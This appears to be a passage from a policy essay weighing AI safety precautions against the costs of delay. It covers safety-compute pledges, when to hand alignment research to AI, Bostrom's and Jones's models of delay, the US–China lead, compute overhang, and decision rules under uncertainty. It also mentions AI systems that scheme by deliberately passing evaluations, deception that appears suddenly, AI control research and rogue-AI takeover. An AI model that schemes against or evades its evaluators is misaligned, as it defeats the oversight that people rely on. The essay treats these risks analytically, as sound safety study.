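The company's leaders will be under the most pressure to use all its chips for capabilities just when safety work needs them. Promising computing power to safety work in advance might help, but the best-known promise did not last. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said his team had been struggling for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

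Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, complained in a 2026 interview that the companies' plans to use AI for safety included no numerical commitments. A useful commitment would have to specify the share of a company's total AI labour that goes to safety. Suppose a company's AI systems do the work of 100,000 researchers and it devotes 1% of that labour to safety. It could truthfully say it had added more safety labour than the whole technical safety field had in 2025, while using the other 99% to make its models more capable.

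A useful promise would also state when it takes effect and who checks it. A company could, for example, promise to give half of its AI research labour to safety once AI doubles the speed of its research. METR's estimate for October suggests Anthropic may already be close to that trigger. The promise should also require the company to publish its safety work, which Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring by law. A developer can draft all of this now with little effort. It can lower the share later if alignment turns out to be easy and someone outside the company agrees that the evidence justifies the change.

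### Deciding when to hand over

Companies are likely to hand over alignment research to AI gradually, without deciding to. As AI does more of the work, people check less of it, until they no longer understand how their next model came about. Setting conditions beforehand would be safer. The AI systems should be good at every task that could delay safety work, including conceptual research. Developers should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, because a schemer would deliberately pass the other tests. The tests should closely resemble the real work, and the systems should do well on some kinds of test that nobody has used in training.

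A company with a lead over its rivals also has to choose when to use it. There is a good argument for pausing development once the models can do the research, since earlier models would help less and more capable ones would be more dangerous. Suppose the lead is six months and AI makes alignment research ten times faster. If all the work speeds up equally, the company gets five years' worth of research done. If a quarter of it can't be hurried, because some experiments take time and people need to think, the company gets only about a year and a half's worth. It also has to save part of the lead, since its AI systems will need time to work safely after the handover.

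### Does the plan work where it is needed?

If alignment is easy, the plan will probably succeed, but the company may not have needed it. Most of the preparation would still be useful, because better security protects trade secrets and pipelines that find faults improve products.

The plan is most valuable in the middle case. Researchers can then find the remaining problems in systems they can still study, and cheap AI labour running experiments around the clock could solve many of them before a competitor catches up. Level 5 on Martin's scale depends on AI systems helping to improve oversight, and the Anthropic experiment is good evidence that they can already do some of this work.

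Critics object that the plan fails if alignment is hard, which is when people need it most. The work that remains at level 8 is theory that nobody can test beforehand, which is the kind of work AI does worst. The plan is also somewhat circular, because a developer needs trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Carlsmith answers that the first automated researchers only have to be as good as human experts, and that people can check experts' work. This is reasonable for the first generation, but every later generation depends on the safety assessment of the one before it. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right, ten would all be right only about 60% of the time.

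Carlsmith points out that if alignment is hard, automated research could still help by producing evidence of the difficulty. Thousands of failed attempts to remove deception from a model might persuade governments to stop when arguments had not. That works only if the failures are visible, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst ones not to be. The essay *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make developers complacent and leave little margin if the method suddenly failed, and it proposes experiments to look for early signs of failure. A developer should run these experiments before the crunch period and write down which results would make it stop, because once that period begins, months of encouraging results and a release date will make stopping harder.

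## What does early precaution cost if alignment turns out to be easy?

A company that spends two years preparing for the crunch period may find that its ordinary training methods were good enough. Governments that built inspection systems or slowed development would then have gained little or nothing from doing so. Besides the money spent, there would be harms that are harder to see, such as medicines that arrive later and regulators who keep powers they no longer need.

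### Six kinds of cost

| Cost | Measures that incur it most | What is left if alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct spending | Secure chips, inspectors, research grants, security | Protection against theft, better-tested products, trained staff |
| Delayed benefits | Pacing, waiting periods, limits on training | Very little, though people can go on using existing models |
| Competitive position | Limits that bind one company or country, readable designs that need more computing power | Nothing, if a rival has used the time to catch up |
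| Concentrated power | Licensing, treaty bodies, chips that obey signed rules | The regulators and licensed companies may keep the power |
| Rules built around the wrong tests | Thresholds for training operations, limits on perplexity, required safety reports | Companies go on paying for tests that measure little |
| Lost credibility | Early pauses, public warnings with dates attached | Fewer people listen to the next warning |

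Preparation costs far less than slowing down. In 2025, 600 people worked on technical AI safety. If a government doubled that number, at $1 million a year for each new person including computing power, it would spend $600 million a year. Suppose AI would add one percentage point to yearly growth in the United States, where output is about $29 trillion. A one-year delay would then lower output by about 1%, or $290 billion a year, until the economy caught up, which is almost 500 times the yearly cost of the new researchers.

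Some of the tools have drawbacks that their price doesn't reflect, though. A guarantee processor might add very little to the price of a chip, but whoever signs its rules could keep that power after the reason for it is gone.

### What a year's delay costs people alive today

Most of the case against delay is about medicine. About 62 million people die each year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they would permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that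 the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

Few people propose never launching, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom's formula for life expectancy if the launch comes after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and p(t) the chance of catastrophe if the launch comes at time t. The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is what they can expect afterwards, reduced by the share who died waiting.

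The table uses this formula to show how a one-year delay changes each person's life expectancy, in years, when the risk without a delay is 10%.

| Risk after the delay | Bostrom's main assumptions | With the actual death rate | If AI adds only 20 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no improvement) | −30 | −8 | −0.3 |
| 9% | −16 | +5 | +0.2 |
| 8% | −3 | +19 | +0.8 |
| 7% | +11 | +33 | +1.4 |
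| 5% | +38 | +61 | +2.6 |

On Bostrom's main assumptions, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 2.2 percentage points. Those assumptions include a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million deaths. The model overstates deaths in the near future because it gives young and old people the same death rate. With the actual rate, a cut of 0.6 points is enough. The last column returns to Bostrom's death rate and uses a more modest case from the same paper, in which life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. The break-even point is again about 0.6 points, but far less is at stake either way.

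If alignment is easy, the delay removes almost no risk, so the loss is roughly the amount in the top row. It ranges from about four months to 30 years of life per person, depending mainly on how much medical progress AI would deliver.

The best length of delay depends heavily on the assumptions. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. Discounting future years at 3% raises it to 2.6 years. With the same discounting, if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best wait is zero. Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow and the work is soon done when progress is fast.

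Bostrom would move quickly until the first very capable system exists, then pause for months or a few years. He expects safety work to go fastest just after that point, because researchers can study the system itself. This plan depends on the developer recognising the moment and having a long enough lead to pause, and Bostrom puts current leads at a small number of months.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing, and he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does warn that choosing the best date all things considered requires weighing factors he left out, the largest being the interests of people not yet born. He also accepts that effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify much longer waits.

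### Counting future people and counting income

Bostrom had considered unborn people in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, loses the potential for more than 10¹³ lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers can simulate people. For a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible, reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

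By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion. That is millions of times less than the break-even cuts in the table, and the difference comes entirely from whether potential people count. The 2003 result also depends on future lives counting as much as present ones, however distant, and on the delay not creating other dangers.

Hardly any government reasons on longtermist grounds. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would require reducing the risk of catastrophe even if people now alive had to make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments cannot use it to set policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

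Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed extinction against income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). His results depend heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it, and that a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, another year of AI adds 0.1 to welfare through growth and subtracts 0.01 × (6 + ln c) through risk, where c is how many times richer people have become. These are equal when ln c is 4, so society would use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, with a relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, society would stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%.

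Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, assumed the economy could also grow without advanced AI and found a weaker case for accepting high risk. If alignment is easy and AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, a needless one-year delay would leave people about 7% poorer in each later year than they would have been without it.

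### How much spending makes sense

Spending money on safety while AI development continues avoids most of these losses. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American agencies typically value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person. He also points to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home.

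How much to spend depends on the product of the risk, the value of remaining life (about 180 times a year's consumption), and how much a given increase in spending lowers the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction within ten years, half of which spending can remove. Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. Even with spending this ineffective, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. These figures give no weight to future generations.

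Under the baseline assumptions, his equation implies that spending should fall to zero when the risk is about 0.24%. Someone confident enough that alignment is easy to put the risk below that should spend nothing. This result depends on a guess about how effective the spending would be, for which there is little evidence. Nobody knows what a trillion dollars of alignment research would achieve, and the field could not absorb that much money because it trains supervisors too slowly.

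Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he tried. For the United States that is about $290 billion, roughly 500 times the cost of the 600 researchers at $1 million each. Present spending could therefore grow many times before reaching a level he would regret if alignment turned out to be easy.

### Would China pull ahead?

Losing a lead does the most harm if alignment is easy, because the first country to build a very capable system would then have one that follows its instructions. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks, who argued that "every month counts" because America is only six to nine months ahead. Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable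 Pacing*, nobody had a clear answer.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated how an American slowdown would affect Chinese developers. It put them six to seven months behind, and thought they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. It calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind the leader. One form is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's output. Chinese companies can also buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, copy published methods, and steal secrets.

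Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this gives them a lead of about 13 months, about half of which Chinese companies win back by distilling American models. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. A rule that halved American companies' computing power would therefore shorten their lead by about three months, far less than half. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for six months might not shorten the lead at all, because Chinese companies would also wait six months for something new to copy.

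The evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary widely. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences last, America's lead should grow, but an American slowdown would slow China less, because Chinese companies would be getting less help from American models. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have benefited most from following American models in coding, where a model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Coding is the ability that matters most for automating AI research. The argument also doesn't extend to a long American halt, because Chinese companies would eventually catch up, even if they moved slowly.

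Qian doubts that China has hidden advantages that would let it surge ahead during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

The gap also depends on American policy. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, estimates made in 2026 will understate the cost of pausing.

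American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown, although ChinaTalk thinks their customers would not necessarily move to Chinese products.

### Does a pause store up a dangerous jump?

Chip factories and researchers keep working while companies pause large training runs. When the pause ends, companies can use all the accumulated chips and research at once. This is called an overhang, and Bostrom's 2026 paper lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. Progress might then be more explosive than if it had been steady, and people would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

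If the world's computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a two-year pause, and the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, companies could train with about 87 times as much effective computing power after the pause as before it (3.3² × 2³). A developer that used it all in one run would skip several generations of models that researchers could have studied.

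Both growth rates would probably fall during a real pause. Investors buy chips because they expect to train and sell better models, so a credible two-year pause would reduce orders. Many new algorithms also come from large experiments, which a limit on training would restrict. Governments could raise the limit in steps when the pause ended. An 87-fold increase is about six and a half doublings, so a limit that doubled every three months would spread it over more than a year and a half. A gradual increase works only if the limit is still enforceable, and companies that had waited two years would press hard for a faster one.

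Opponents of a pause also cannot claim both that it delays later benefits by its full length and that progress leaps back to its old path afterwards. A two-year pause followed by rapid catching up might delay medical progress by only one year, and if there is no catching up, there is no dangerous jump. If alignment is easy, the jump would be hard on workers and institutions but would not produce systems that people cannot control. The overhang is mainly a worry in the middle case, where researchers need to learn from each generation before they build the next.

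### When the feared disaster does not come

People who warn about too much precaution usually cite American nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and regulators then required expensive changes to plants already under construction. They did not approve another new reactor until 2012. Power companies burned coal instead, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. On this account, rules written to prevent rare accidents led to routine deaths from coal smoke that few people noticed.

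Historians and economists dispute how much of this was due to regulation. Orders for reactors had collapsed before the accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates were high, and many projects were badly managed. The strict rules may also have contributed to the good safety record that critics cite. The least disputed lesson is that changing the requirements for half-built plants cost much more than settling them beforehand would have, which supports writing AI safety rules before companies start their largest training runs.

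The year 2000 computer problem is the standard example of a false alarm. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs, roughly 1% of annual output. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few failures. Defenders of the spending replied that programmers had fixed thousands of real faults. They also argued that countries such as Italy relied less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that American suppliers had already made.

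The argument over whether the Y2K repairs were necessary has never been fully settled, because successful repairs and a false alarm would have looked the same. This problem would be worse for AI precautions. Programmers could at least test for Y2K failures by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody can run a future model early to learn whether it would have been safe.

Bostrom warns that pausing too early can make people less willing to pause later, when it would help, and that ignored calls for a pause can discredit those who made them. In March 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies continued, and no catastrophe followed. Critics can easily cite this against the next letter, although it is not evidence about more capable systems. People who give warnings can limit the damage to their credibility by saying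 beforehand what they expect to happen, how likely it is, and what result would change their minds.

### Ways to cut the cost

A restriction can be written to expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it. This addresses Bostrom's worry that a brief pause could become permanent. He suggests that each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may say "not today", especially if they are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades. With a two-year expiry date, a mistaken restriction causes at most two years of delay unless lawmakers renew it. But political deadlock could also let the restriction lapse while the danger remains. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by letting only the restriction expire and keeping the inspectors and chip records, which cost little and take years to rebuild.

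Option value is also a reason to take measures in stages, with light preparation before more burdensome limits. Rules can also start strict and be relaxed later. In 2023 Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote the country's first rules on generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The early approvals amounted to licences, and have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many hours on the required tests, most of which check for political and social content, so a rule can keep its original focus even after it is relaxed.

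Exemptions protect some of AI's benefits. A limit on only the largest training runs would not have stopped AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which needed a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier language model. Hospitals and drug companies could also keep using every existing model. But exemptions cannot protect the benefits that only a superintelligence could deliver, which make up most of Bostrom's 1,400 years. Each exemption is also a possible loophole. Bostrom singles out national security, because exempting it could move the most advanced work into military projects, with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent alignment research.

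## Which decisions hold up at every level of difficulty?

Expiry dates and exemptions make a precaution less burdensome if alignment proves easy, but a government still has to decide whether to take the precaution before it knows how hard alignment is. Estimates of how likely each case is vary widely. In 2023 an Anthropic researcher wrote that views inside the company ranged from optimistic to very pessimistic. On average, staff gave roughly equal weight to every scenario, because there was almost no evidence either way. A government can avoid relying on such probabilities by looking for a choice that nobody would regret very much, whichever case comes true.

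### The smallest largest regret

Around 1950 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for people who cannot put firm probabilities on events. Under this rule, they work out the largest regret each action could bring, meaning the most it could fall short of the best possible result. They then choose the action with the smallest figure.

The table applies Savage's rule to three plans, using invented scores out of 100 that cover both the benefits and the possible harms of AI.

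| Plan | Score: easy | Score: middle | Score: hard | Regret: easy | Regret: middle | Regret: hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare, and keep the option to slow down | 95 | 70 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Halt now | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Preparing wins because its largest regret is 30, although it is the best plan only in the middle case.

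A robust choice is not always the best one, though. If the easy, middle and hard cases are equally likely, preparing has an expected score of 61.7, halting 56.7 and racing 46.7. Someone who instead gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 gets expected scores of 42.5 for preparing, 54 for halting and 22 for racing, and should therefore halt. MIRI's researchers take a similar position.

The best plan depends on the probabilities of the easy (e), middle (m) and hard (h) cases. Halting beats preparing when 30h is more than 35e + 10m. This requires a hard-case probability above 25% if the rest of the probability is all on the middle case, or above about 54% if the rest is all on the easy case. Racing is the best plan only if the easy case has a probability of at least 80%. Two people who put the hard case at 5% and 24% could therefore both choose to prepare, as long as neither puts the easy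 case at 80% or more.

### Faults in Savage's rule

Adding an option that nobody wants can change what the rule recommends. Suppose we add a plan to destroy most of the world's AI chips, which scores 10 in the easy and middle cases and 90 in the hard one. The best score in the hard case is now 90, so the largest regret rises to 70 for preparing and stays at 40 for halting. The rule now recommends halting, even though the new plan is tied for worst of the four, with a largest regret of 90.

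The answer also changes if people measure regret as a share of the best possible result. Preparing then loses 60% of that result in the hard case (30 points out of 50), while halting never loses more than 40%. Someone who cares most about salvaging something from a bad situation might prefer this measure and therefore halt.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, list further faults in the rule. It can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. When a group uses it, an opinion counts the same however many people hold it, and participants can change the outcome by lying about how seriously they take each possible future. In a negotiation over AI, both companies and campaigners would have reasons to lie in this way.

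### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes worked at RAND, an American research institute, on robust decision making, a method for problems where people cannot agree on how the world works, how probable different futures are, or what counts as a good outcome. They call a strategy robust if it has small regret across a wide range of futures, as judged by people with different values.

An analyst builds a computer model that can generate hundreds to millions of possible futures. Someone proposes a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which the strategy does badly. The analyst revises the strategy to cope with those futures and searches again. The decision makers then know in which futures the strategy still does badly, and can argue about whether those are likely enough to matter.

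When Lempert and colleagues tried this on global sustainable development over the 21st century, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. Strategies that changed in response to events did better. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive. The post *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests something similar for AI. It largely endorses AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, but argues that the pace of development should change as evidence about alignment difficulty improves.

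Lempert and colleagues warn that decision makers sometimes pretend to be adaptable to put off hard choices. This is a serious problem for the preparation plan, because a developer that prepares but never slows down is really racing. Suppose the developer would use its option to slow down with probability q, and would otherwise get the racing scores in the middle and hard cases. Its expected score in the hard case falls to 20q, and its largest regret rises to 50 − 20q. Preparing then beats halting only if q exceeds one half.

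The companies' record in 2026 does not settle whether q is that high. OpenAI paused training several times and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

### The seven choices in each case

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that people carry out each measure reasonably well.

| Choice | Lead time | How reversible | Easy case | Middle case | Hard case | What would reverse the judgement |
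|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep models' reasoning readable | Developers must decide before each large training run | Easy to give up, hard to restore once companies depend on opaque designs | Loss of computing power, perhaps large | Large gain | Large gain, mainly as a source of warnings | Another proven way to see what a model is doing, or proof that capable models stop writing out their reasoning on any design |
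| Compute governance | Months for a chip registry, two to five years for secure chips | A registry is easy to drop, but control over secure chips is hard to take back | Small gain from less theft and smuggling | Gain | Large gain, because a halt depends on it | Cheap attacks on secure chips, or no key holder that rival states accept |
| Treaty talks | About five years, two at the quickest | Easy before ratification, harder afterwards | Little effect until limits apply, then a loss | Gain | Essential for a lasting halt | Evidence that a state could hide a dangerous training run |
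| Conditional rules | One to seven years for a law | Easy if the rule expires | Small loss from extra testing | Large gain if the trigger fires in time | Gain only if the rule can become a ban | Models that pass the tests without being aligned |
| More alignment researchers | 12 to 18 months, or three years for supervisors | Easy, since people can change jobs | Small loss | Large gain | Some gain, mostly from theory | Evidence that AI can judge alignment research reliably |
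| Safety culture | Years | Easy to lose, slow to rebuild | Small gain from fewer accidents | Large gain | Gain only if the company is willing to stop | Evidence that staff warnings do not change managers' decisions |
| Prepare for the crunch period | Months for pipelines, two to three years or more for strong security | Mostly easy | Small gain from better products and security | Largest gain | Uncertain, since it could reveal the difficulty or hide it | Signs that automated research contains errors nobody notices |

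Most of these choices have little downside if alignment is easy. Readable reasoning might be an exception, because avoiding looped models could take much more computing power. An industry standard would spread that burden evenly but not remove it.

The table rates each choice separately, but several work only together. Secure chips do little in the hard case unless a treaty or law uses them, and a conditional rule needs trained people to run its tests.

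A measure can also be a good choice at every level of difficulty without being urgent. Josh Clymer, in his plan for the fictional developer Magma, rated measures partly by how much they benefit from starting early. He gave a low rating to AI defences against other people's dangerous systems, because he expects AI strong enough to provide those defences to be able to work out how to use itself for them.

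### Choices that help in one case and harm in another

| Choice | Where it helps | Where it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Automate AI research as fast as possible | Easy case: the benefits arrive sooner | Middle and hard cases: people have less time to find faults and check less of the research |
| Halt now | Hard case: people gain time for theory or for a lasting ban | Easy case: medical and economic benefits arrive later. Middle case: researchers cannot learn from more capable models |
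| Improve RLHF | Easy case: products become safer and more useful | Hard case: models look safe and people miss the warning signs |
| Train frontier models in order to study them | Middle case: faults appear while people can still fix them | Hard case: the danger arrives sooner |

A company can prepare for automated research without bringing the crunch period forward, for example by writing graded research problems and protecting its model weights. The first row of this table is therefore consistent with the last row of the previous one.

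In 2023, a critic of Anthropic made the argument in the last row. The critic wrote that continuing to train larger models is fine if alignment is easy, but very risky if the problem is nearly impossible and deception appears suddenly. The critic also complained that a company that gives every scenario equal weight can answer any objection to training larger models by pointing to a scenario where that is safe.

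The critic wanted Anthropic to stop and work out how abilities had emerged in existing models before building larger ones. After a small increase in size, models had gone from getting almost no three-digit addition problems right to getting about 80% right, and nobody could explain why. A company that could not predict this jump was unlikely to predict when a dangerous ability would appear.

An Anthropic researcher has argued that work on easy scenarios is necessary for harder ones, because nobody can study how simple safety techniques fail until those techniques exist.

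Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers who cannot solve alignment can still catch and fix misaligned models. This is a good plan if alignment is moderately difficult, but it might fail if alignment is very hard, because people may not be able to detect the misalignment.

A further problem arises when several companies make the same choice separately. Suppose the risk of going ahead is in fact too high, and each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it acceptable. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The most optimistic company therefore sets the risk for everyone, and a company that finds it is more optimistic than its rivals should doubt its own estimate.

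### Should researchers spread their effort or concentrate it?

Some alignment researchers want the field to divide its effort in proportion to the probability of each level of difficulty. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, they would put about 75% of the work into methods that would succeed even then. They argue that it would be foolish to fail at alignment in a moderately difficult world because everyone had dismissed the simple methods that would have worked.

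Others would put effort where it changes the outcome most. In 2023, an Anthropic researcher describing the company's views gave the example of research that raises the chance of success from 20% to 30% in a relatively optimistic scenario, and called such work the most efficient use of extra effort at the time.

A simple model shows where the two views differ. Let pᵢ be the probability of case i, xᵢ the share of effort spent on it, and kᵢ how useful effort is there. Suppose each doubling of effort within a case brings the same gain, so the expected value of the work is Σ pᵢkᵢ ln xᵢ. The best shares are then proportional to pᵢkᵢ.

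If effort is equally useful in every case, each case's share of the effort should match its probability, and the first group is right. But suppose effort is ten times as useful in the middle case as in the hard case, and useless in the easy case. A person who gives the middle case a probability of 30% and the hard case 60% should still put 83% of the effort into the middle case.

One company can specialise if others cover the rest, so the advice for a company may differ from the advice for the whole field. Companies already have a commercial reason to improve methods like RLHF. They have no such reason to fund theory that would help only if alignment turns out to be hard, so governments and charities probably do more good by funding that theory.

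### Rejecting good approaches or trusting bad ones

Worley, in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, would rather researchers ignore an approach that would have worked than pursue one that fails unexpectedly. He assumes most outcomes are close to either complete success or existential catastrophe, so trusting a bad approach is by far the worse mistake.

If trusting a bad approach does 100 units of harm and rejecting a good one does 5 through lost time, a developer should reject any approach with more than about a 4.8% chance of failing (5/105). An approach that is 90% likely to work would not be good enough. But if time is short and there is no other approach, rejecting a good one could also lead to catastrophe. If both mistakes do 100 units of harm, the developer should accept any approach that is more likely to work than not.

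Worley's preference is sound for deciding which methods to rely on in a very capable system, if people can wait for better ones. It is less suitable for deciding which research to fund, because trying a doubtful method on a small model costs little and researchers might learn something from its failure.

### When few people are willing to act

How willing governments and companies are to slow down is also unknown. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, has sketched separate plans for different levels of political will. At the highest level, the United States and China agree on a long slowdown. With less support, one government helps the leading company gain time, or that company uses its lead to work on safety. Near the lowest level, a few worried employees do what they can inside a company that is not slowing down.

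Secure chips and treaty preparation matter most if political will is high. Better monitoring and ready-made research pipelines are useful even to a handful of employees with a small budget.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance of something like Plan A happening. In the earlier payoff example, a person who gave the hard case a 60% probability expected a score of 54 from halting. But if a company halts and its rivals race on, the world gets the racing score of 22. With a 20% chance that rivals join the halt, the expected score falls to 28.4, well below the 42.5 for preparing. Halting is the better plan only if that chance is above 64%. This comparison is somewhat biased toward preparing, because rivals that raced on would also lower the score for preparing.

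Someone who expects alignment to be hard might therefore be right to prepare, for now, while also trying to make a joint halt more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists common objections to Plan A, including that America or China would never agree and that alignment is easy, so nobody needs to slow down. Someone who raises the political objection might still support a less demanding plan, but someone who thinks alignment is easy would first need evidence that it might not be.

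### Can anyone compare these choices at all?

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that people who want to do the most good for everyone, at every time and place, cannot rank such choices, because their actions affect many futures that nobody has thought of. He calls this problem unawareness. The futures people have thought of are also a biased sample, because people tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss.

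On this view, any single probability for all the possibilities that people have missed would be arbitrary. An honest person should keep a set of estimates and call one action better than another only if it does better under every estimate in the set.

DiGiovanni tests this on AI control, the use of safeguards to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned. He values a future run by rogue AI at between 0 and 1, and a future run by well-meaning humans at between 0.2 and 2. In one set of guesses, control research has a value of +0.0058 if the human future is worth 2, and −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2 and nothing else changes. He also allows that control research could make an AI takeover more likely, for example by making companies complacent. He concludes that concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer this research to doing nothing.

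The same reasoning applies to the payoff example. Preparing beats halting if the probabilities are equal, but halting beats preparing if they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Anyone who finds both sets of probabilities reasonable would have to say that neither plan is better. Savage's rule still picks one, but its choice depends on the table including every case that matters.

Lempert and colleagues admit that robust decision making is most likely to go wrong when analysts leave out important futures, so they advise including doubtful ones. The short list of easy, middle and hard cases leaves out, for example, a future in which alignment succeeds and a government seizes power using obedient AI and control over everyone's chips. Secure chips would do a great deal of harm in that future.

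The objection has much less force for ordinary goals. DiGiovanni accepts that people can usually estimate the local effects of their actions well enough to choose. A government that wants its citizens to survive the next 20 years does not need to know whether humans or rogue AI would make better use of distant galaxies. A precaution could still backfire, but the government can look for evidence of complacency or abuse of power and change course. DiGiovanni's rule also gives no reason to prefer doing nothing, so a government that accepted it would still have to choose on other grounds, such as its duty to the people it governs.
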